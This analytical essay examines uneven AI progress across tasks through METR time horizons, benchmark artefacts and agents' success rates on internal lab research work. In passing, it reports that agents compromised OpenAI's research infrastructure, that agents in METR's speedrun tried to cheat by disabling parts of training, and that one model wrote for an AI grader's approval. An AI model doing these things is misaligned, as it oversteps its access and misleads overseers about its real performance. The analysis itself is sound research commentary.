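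Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both $h$ and $\beta$. In those cases, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, about the average on its own tasks, and looked for the horizon that would produce the published score. Take a benchmark with three tasks that need 15, 60 and 240 minutes and leave no room for guessing:

1. With a horizon of 60 minutes, the formula gives success rates of 77%, 50% and 23%, an average of 50%.
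2. With a horizon of 150 minutes, it gives 88%, 69% and 40%, an average of 66%.
3. A model that improves from 50% to 66% has therefore extended its horizon 2.5 times.

These were METR's estimates in 2025:

| Field | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and programming | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
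| Tesla's self-driving software | not comparable | about 20 months |

Computer use was far behind but improving at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings, or 23 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. This fits METR's description of computer use as about two years behind.

Perception seems to have been part of the problem. METR cites a finding from OSWorld, a test of computer use from screenshots, that 75% of failures came from inaccurate mouse clicks. If accurate clicking turned all of those failures into successes, a model that had completed 20% of the tasks would complete 80%. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where models can read a web page's underlying structure as text, so poor clicking can't fully explain the gap.

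At the time, METR couldn't tell whether fields with short horizons would catch up or stagnate. Models have since caught up on OSWorld. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 completed 75.0% of tasks on a corrected version of the test, while people had completed about 72% of the original tasks. A field can therefore lag for years and still catch up.

Self-driving is the clearest case of slower growth. At one doubling every 20 months, performance improves eightfold in five years, compared with more than 30,000-fold at one doubling every four months. However, Tesla's software is not a language model that reasons in writing, and METR used a different method to assess it, so this comparison provides little evidence about reasoning training.

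METR is cautious about the exact numbers because many of the benchmarks have no measured human times. For its mock AIME, it assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. The estimated trends are fairly sensitive to such assumptions.

The comparison also can't test whether checkable answers matter, because software can score all the benchmarks for language models. METR says benchmarks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to improve on with reinforcement learning. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that mechanical scoring biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks.

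### Work without an answer key

Creative writing has no correct answer that software can check it against, and early reasoning models barely improved at it. Epoch AI found almost no benefit on Lech Mazur's short-fiction benchmark. OpenAI reportedly found minimal improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview in personal writing and editing.

In *AI #196*, his Thanksgiving 2026 newsletter, Mowshowitz still calls AI models "remarkably bad" at writing. He also reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, which lets software check every step, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. If the claim holds up, the contrast with writing is striking, though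 the view of AI writing is one critic's opinion and not a measurement.

Fiction is a poor test of the explanation because people disagree about which fiction is good. METR's 20 November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included professional tasks that depend on judgment and matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks, based on MIT Technology Review's coverage.

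In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR researchers rated the designs and did not consider any of them useful. Even so, METR judged newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, which it had judged "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are compatible if a design can be competent without being one that METR would want to use.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the same or similar material before Opus 5.5 came out. METR (2026) lists a dataset of rated conceptual arguments among the five tasks it ran during 10 business days of access to that model.

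The philosophy task suggests that how checkable a task is depends partly on how much work it takes to get reliable answers to check against. Software can easily compare a model's score for an argument with an expert's, but it is hard to collect enough trusted scores because each one takes an expert's time and experts may disagree. A developer therefore can't produce millions of philosophical arguments with reliable ratings, as they could with sums that have known answers.

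Both results are consistent with models being weaker on tasks that are hard to check, but they are limited evidence of how fast models are improving on those tasks. Ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" have no units, so they can't be converted into a doubling time, and they depend on the standards of METR's own staff. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomes the more creative evaluations and says he isn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but he thinks much more work is needed.

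Models also got better at designing evaluations, which is a reason to doubt that progress is limited to tasks that can be checked automatically. Developers may train models to do AI research, but they are unlikely to have trained them much on designing evaluations that METR's staff would like, so some of that gain probably carried over from other skills.

### Whether skill carries over

Success on written proofs is some of the best evidence that training can work without an answer key. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model earned 35 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write full proofs. Former medallists marked its work. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI developed general techniques for hard-to-check tasks for this project, and sees this as a sign that reasoning training can extend to more kinds of work. Still, mathematicians usually agree on whether a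 short proof is correct, so proofs are easier to mark than essays or research plans.

Developers can also write marking criteria for a task and have another model check which ones an answer meets. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $m_k$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward can be

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k m_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

This gives partial credit, so the model can learn from a question even when none of its attempts is fully correct. Suppose it makes 8 attempts at a medical question and none is perfect, but 2 earn a reward of 0.7 and 6 earn 0.4. The mean is 0.475 and the standard deviation is about 0.13. GRPO gives the 2 better attempts an advantage of +1.73 and the other 6 an advantage of −0.58, the same values as if 2 had been correct and 6 wrong. If only a perfect answer earned a reward, all 8 advantages would be zero.

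Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Rubrics as Rewards*. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, their best version scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a single overall rating of each answer from the marking model. HealthBench also uses written criteria and a marking model, so some of the gain could come from learning to score well under that kind of marking.

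Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wants, and that it seems very good at producing work an AI grader will rate highly. If he is right, an AI grader can replace a missing answer key in training only as far as its judgments match what people want.

GDPval, a benchmark built by OpenAI, extends the evidence to ordinary professional work in 44 occupations, with tasks such as preparing a legal brief or a care plan. A program could not check most of this work against a fixed answer. Experienced professionals compared models' work with human work without knowing which was which. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 matched or beat the human professional in 38.8% of comparisons, and that GPT-5.2, released four months later, did so in 70.9%.

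A gain on GDPval is good evidence that progress extends beyond answers software can check, but it doesn't prove that skill carried over from mathematics and code. OpenAI sells its models to professionals and may have trained GPT-5.2 on similar assignments, which could also explain the gain. The test also provides clear instructions and the necessary files, so models don't have to decide what is worth doing.

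Two other results are closer to a direct test of transfer. Reflection's Beam improved at browsing during a training phase with no browsing tasks. Epoch AI found that o1 and two versions of o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which tests creative, open-ended answers. GPT-4.5 lost despite its reputation for good writing and probably more training compute. Epoch still expects reasoning to keep helping most on tasks where answers are easy to check.

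### What developers choose to train

Developers train models on some skills more than others, and this surely affects scores. Models may improve most at the skills developers choose to train, but this is hard to test because developers don't publish a breakdown of their training tasks. Commercial value alone doesn't predict the gains well. Few customers pay for solutions to problems like those in AIME, a school mathematics competition, yet scores on it rose faster than on almost any other test. Epoch thinks developers put a lot of effort into mathematics and programming partly because people find success there impressive.

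Price doesn't predict success within programming either. METR reports no significant correlation between o1's success and a job's price range on SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance software jobs with known prices. This result covers only one early reasoning model, and a developer that trained its model on software in general would improve it at cheap jobs as well as expensive ones.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta clearly want to sell personal assistants, but their agents are still unreliable at everyday tasks. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, leading agents failed more than a third of attempts on ShellBench, a test that simulates personal tasks with emails, calendars, receipts and outdated information. In one task, agents overlooked the need for someone to collect a child from school in 79.5% of attempts. In another,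 they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of attempts. Commercial demand evidently hasn't been enough to make agents reliably notice details that no one points out to them.

Success rates also vary between tasks inside an AI company, even though the company has strong reasons to automate them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

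Developers prefer to train on tasks they can check, so it is difficult to tell whether gains come from the choice of training tasks or from the ease of checking them. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* gives an example. METR found that agents did better on the coding benchmark MirrorCode than on its own time-horizon tasks. It suggested that the reason could be MirrorCode's precise, checkable specifications, companies' existing training on similar tasks, or both.

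In the same analysis, GPT-5.4 rated METR's tasks on various traits from inside each task's environment. The ratings for simple, measurable traits explained little of how hard the tasks were for AI. This is evidence against any single, simple rule for difficulty, but only within METR's set. All of those tasks are scored automatically and most are technical, so they vary too little to show how much checkability matters across different kinds of work.

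### What a test can hide or exaggerate

Guessing makes gains on multiple-choice tests look smaller than they are. GPQA Diamond has four options, so a model that guesses every answer scores about 25%. If $s$ is the score, the share of questions a model can answer without guessing is roughly $(s - 0.25)/0.75$. This correction lowers GPT-4o's score from 50.6% to 34% and o1's from 77.3% to 70%, which widens the gain from 27 points to 36. AIME answers are hard to guess, so a similar correction would hardly change those scores. Part of the difference between the gains on the two tests therefore comes from their formats.

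When models score near the maximum, a test also stops showing which tasks are harder. METR found that the time people need to answer a GPQA Diamond question was a good guide to its difficulty for GPT-4 Turbo but not for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Errors in a few questions may be one reason.

Converting scores to time horizons can also exaggerate a gain. When METR assumed a slope of 0.6 for the programming test LiveCodeBench, it overestimated the progress of strong models such as o4-mini, because the true slope is much steeper. With a steep slope, a small increase in the horizon turns many failures into successes. Assuming a flatter slope makes that increase in the horizon look much larger than it was.

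Because METR's older set had few tasks near the leading models' horizons, one or two extra successes could noticeably raise an estimate. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* suggests that a developer could exploit this by training on cybersecurity and machine-learning problems like those in the set, but it doesn't show that anyone has.

Scoring rules also affect how capable a model appears. On ShellBench, researchers ran each task three times. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, but it succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. A model that succeeded in exactly two of the three runs on every task would average 67%, but it would score zero if a task counted only when all three runs succeeded.

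Changing the harness can reverse the ranking of two models. GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi, but worse in Anthropic's Claude Code. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. But the choice of model generally mattered more than the choice of harness.

A model's overall index score can rise even when its score on one of the tests falls. GPT-6.2 Sol scored higher than its predecessor on the overall index but lower on SWE-Atlas-QnA, in which a model answers questions about a large body of code. In an index that averages ten tests equally, 1-point gains on nine tests offset a 9-point loss on the tenth. A single lower score could be noise, but someone who wants a model to explain unfamiliar code should check that test as well as the index.

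### Which explanations fit best

The structure of a task and how easy its answers are to check best explain why gains differ, and each explains cases the other can't. Answers in GeoBench and SimpleQA-Verified are easy to check, so a lack of useful intermediate steps is the likelier explanation for their small gains. Designing an evaluation takes many steps, so the lack of an easy and reliable check better explains the poor results there. Contest mathematics has both useful steps and answers that are easy to check, and it has seen some of the largest gains.

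Ease of checking seems to influence how fast models improve at a task more than it sets a fixed limit. Models have improved at proofs and professional assignments that lack a simple answer key, and Lean lets software check some mathematical work that once needed an expert marker. Better checking won't make up for missing facts unless the model can look them up.

Developers' choices probably explain many of the differences among tasks that are equally easy to check, but outsiders can't measure how many without knowing what the models were trained on. Flaws in the tests matter most when two models have similar scores or when models are already near a test's maximum score. Such flaws probably don't explain a 30-point difference in factual recall, or why METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful.

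## Performance on research work inside the laboratories

AI agents have become much better at real research tasks inside the companies that build them, but they are far less reliable there than benchmark scores suggest. AI research is a good field for checking whether higher benchmark scores carry over to ordinary work, because OpenAI has published monthly success rates and Google has published similar figures for a single period.

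### How OpenAI measures success

OpenAI's latest figures, released on 18 November 2026 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, are estimates of how often agents completed a task on their own.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had done on the shorter ones in March.

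The tasks are requests that OpenAI's own staff gave to coding agents during their work. In a September report, OpenAI said it used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It counted only tasks whose real outcome it could establish, and its chart left out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The technology writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026) that OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so some of these details may have changed.

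Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can change the success rate a lot. Suppose agents attempt 150 tasks, of which 46 clearly succeed, 54 clearly fail and 50 have no clear outcome. The published rate, which excludes those 50, would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 64%.

The reported success rate also depends on whether tasks completed with human help count as successes. In the September data, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A company that counted those tasks as successes would report a rate more than twice as high as one that counted only unaided work.

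### A changing mix of requests

OpenAI warns that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If requests were split evenly between a task that agents complete 79% of the time and one they complete 25% of the time, the overall completion rate would be 52%. If the easier task then made up 80% of requests, the rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents.

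OpenAI's September data suggest that the mix of tasks shifted toward both easier and harder work. Between January and August, agents wrote many more tokens for technical help and for monitoring training runs, which are among the things they do best. But researchers also gave them more high-level and longer tasks. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for these shifts, because a three-hour task gets harder if the researcher stops specifying the method and the agent has to find one. OpenAI could separate changes in the tasks from improvements in the models by rerunning a fixed sample of old requests with each new model.

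Anthropic avoids part of the problem by estimating the share of all its AI research and development, including work that nobody delegates, that Claude leads. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is a looser standard than finishing alone. Claude also produced some of the ratings behind the figure.

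### Good at watching, worse at building

The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI figures with others from its November report, as given in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, and the other rows are narrower tasks.

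| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Some of this spread may come from task length, since answering a question probably takes a person less time than building a training environment. Ease of checking can't fully explain it, because software can test serving code. Perhaps the available tests miss much of what matters in that code, such as whether it stays fast when millions of people use it.

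Researchers also told OpenAI that agents have poor research judgment and produce "AI slop", low-quality work that needs close review. The work can look finished and still contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct.

People still supply most of the main ideas. Infobae reports that researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. These accounts come from interviews, and people may remember their own contributions better than an agent's.

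### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

Naam argues that these company data contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. He compares 80% time horizons on benchmarks and on real work in three steps:

1. On METR's chart, the 80% horizon reaches about 4 hours with Claude Mythos Preview.
2. For newer models, he relies on a rule of thumb that each 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index double the 80% horizon.
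3. He then estimates the 80% horizon on real tasks from the companies' own success rates. He gets about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards.

The benchmark-based horizons are roughly 6 hours, 41 times as long as Google's, and 9 hours, 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Both are projections, because METR can't yet measure the newest models well. But even the 4 hours on METR's chart would be 15 times as long as OpenAI's horizon.

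Naam also says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This claim depends on OpenAI's data alone, since Google has published data for only one period.

The benchmark side of the comparison is disputed. If METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, as Moss argued, much of Naam's gap comes from how METR fits its curve. But another statistical model suggested the opposite, so Moss's figure is weak grounds for dismissing the gap.

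### Why the 80% bar matters so much

A 16-minute horizon seems hard to square with agents that complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. Both can be true if success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Drawing METR's logistic curve through OpenAI's two published rates for each month, and treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives these rough horizons:

| | March | October | Growth |
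|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

Horizons on METR's chart double every four months, which is equivalent to growing 3.4 times in seven months. The 50% horizon on real work grew slightly more slowly, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew much more slowly. How quickly the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening therefore depends largely on the success rate used.

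The 80% figures in this calculation are sensitive to small changes in the published rates because both rates are well below 80%. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would change by only about 5 minutes. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since his figure includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't.

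Ambiguous requests make an 80% success rate especially hard to reach. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that are unclear or impossible, but a busy researcher may forget to mention a file or ask for something that can't work. If 15% of requests were impossible to complete as written, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to succeed on 80% overall. At METR's typical slope of 0.6, this would shorten the 80% horizon by about four-fifths, but the 50% horizon by only a third.

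Naam's 16-minute figure already allows for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools, and he says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But the example suggests the adjustment could be large, and its size depends on how many bad requests one assumes.

### Faster people and harder requests

Naam also argues that the gaps of 33 and 41 times are too large to be explained by the speed of METR's testers alone. An expert in the field might finish a task up to ten times faster than those testers, so a task that METR would list at two and a half hours could take an OpenAI researcher 15 minutes.

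Naam is right that a factor of ten would leave a gap of 3 to 4 times. But it would also account for more than half of the doublings between the benchmark and the real figures, so much of the gap could come from timing different people. This correction applies only if OpenAI's estimates reflect how quickly its own experts work. If they reflect an average programmer's time, Naam's gap is closer to a real difference in what agents can do.

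Harder requests can explain why the gap grows, while a fixed difference in human speed can't. As agents improve, researchers may stop giving them routine three-hour jobs with detailed instructions and start giving them three-hour jobs that call for more judgment. The success rate could then stay flat even as the agents got better. Naam's adjustments for bad requests and tool errors wouldn't correct for this shift. OpenAI's evidence that researchers delegate more high-level work makes it a serious possibility.

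OpenAI also tightened security during the months that Naam compares. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the container service it used for training. It then restored the service with significant new restrictions, and teams had to reconfigure their workflows. Some tasks, such as launching training runs, may have become harder for agents for reasons unrelated to the models' ability.

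Naam's strongest point is about how reliable agents are now. They fail often enough on real research work that a benchmark horizon of several hours does not mean people can safely leave them a job of that length. His evidence that the gap is widening is weaker, because it depends on the 80% bar and on requests whose difficulty may have changed.

### Useful without being reliable

OpenAI's researchers nevertheless use agents heavily. In October, the median researcher's daily agent use was worth about $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and a researcher's agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day. Infobae reports that this was 11 times the level in May. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak.

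Delegating a task can save time even if the agent succeeds much less than 80% of the time, provided checking is quick. If an agent completes a three-hour task 46% of the time, each attempt saves an average of 0.46 × 3 ≈ 1.4 hours of work, so delegating saves time as long as writing the request and checking the result take less than that. For a six-hour task with a 35% success rate, the limit is 2.1 hours. This assumes that failed attempts produce nothing useful and that the researcher catches every failure. A missed error in a training run could waste far more time than delegating saved.

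In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. If output were proportional to headcount, 60% of a team with agents would produce as much as the full team without them, so the agents would multiply each person's output by about 1.7. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred OpenAI's newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. These answers show that staff value the agents, but hypothetical trades are a poor measure of productivity.

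The effect on the models themselves is much smaller than the growth in agent use. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's own index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The two use different benchmarks, so the 2.4-point difference may not be real. Most of the increase in agent use is also too recent to have affected many finished models. METR estimates a larger change at Anthropic, where the pace of progress has roughly doubled, but Anthropic has not published success rates as detailed as OpenAI's.

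### Code that passes but gets rejected

Evidence from outside the laboratories also shows that people would reject some work that passes a test. METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. At that rate, a model that scored 80% on the benchmark would produce an acceptable change for only about 40% of the problems.

A code change can fix a bug and still be hard to read, break the project's conventions or cause problems elsewhere. But OpenAI's audit found that correct fixes fail many of the tests, and maintainers often ask human contributors for revisions too, so a rejected first version may need only a small correction. Because maintainers reject some changes that pass the tests, one should infer a lower level of performance from a SWE-bench score. This would affect the rate of improvement only if the share of rejected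 changes rose or fell as models got better.

### When a person is the better buy

METR has also tried to compare agents with people without setting a pass mark. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on a smaller budget, and the person does on a larger one. The budget covers human labour, model use and computing power for experiments.

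METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than 2. METR estimated that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500.

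The agents started from the project's record of March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. At METR's estimate of the human cost, $10,000 spent on people would make training about 4% faster.

The agents' estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. People would have gained about 1.3% by spending $3,300, so an agent with that horizon is competitive for a small improvement but falls behind when it has more to spend. Agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before it finished. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though he considered most of them just changes to settings.

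METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain. If the $2,500 is an average that includes the easier early improvements, it understates the human cost of the next 1% and makes the agents look worse than they are. The results also predate Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and later models. The agents worked alone, whereas OpenAI's researchers can choose which parts of a project to delegate to AI. But adding a person doesn't guarantee a better result, because METR has found that people sometimes do worse with AI than without it.

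### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

The speedrun has a clear goal and a clock to measure progress. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by a Princeton-led team that included Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz and Stephan Rabanser, tested agents on less clearly defined research. The team obtained the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers from their authors. It gave an agent each question, six days, and thousands of dollars for model use and computing power, then had the original authors review the agents' papers.

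The authors rejected both. They found some of the proposed directions impressive, but the agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day, often because of results from poor or artificial data. When the agents reviewed their own drafts, they noticed many of the problems the authors later raised, but added caveats instead of trying another approach.

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own methods. The records of the agents' work are more informative than the reviewers' verdicts. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent, despite encouragement to use it, so a larger budget alone would probably not have changed either verdict.
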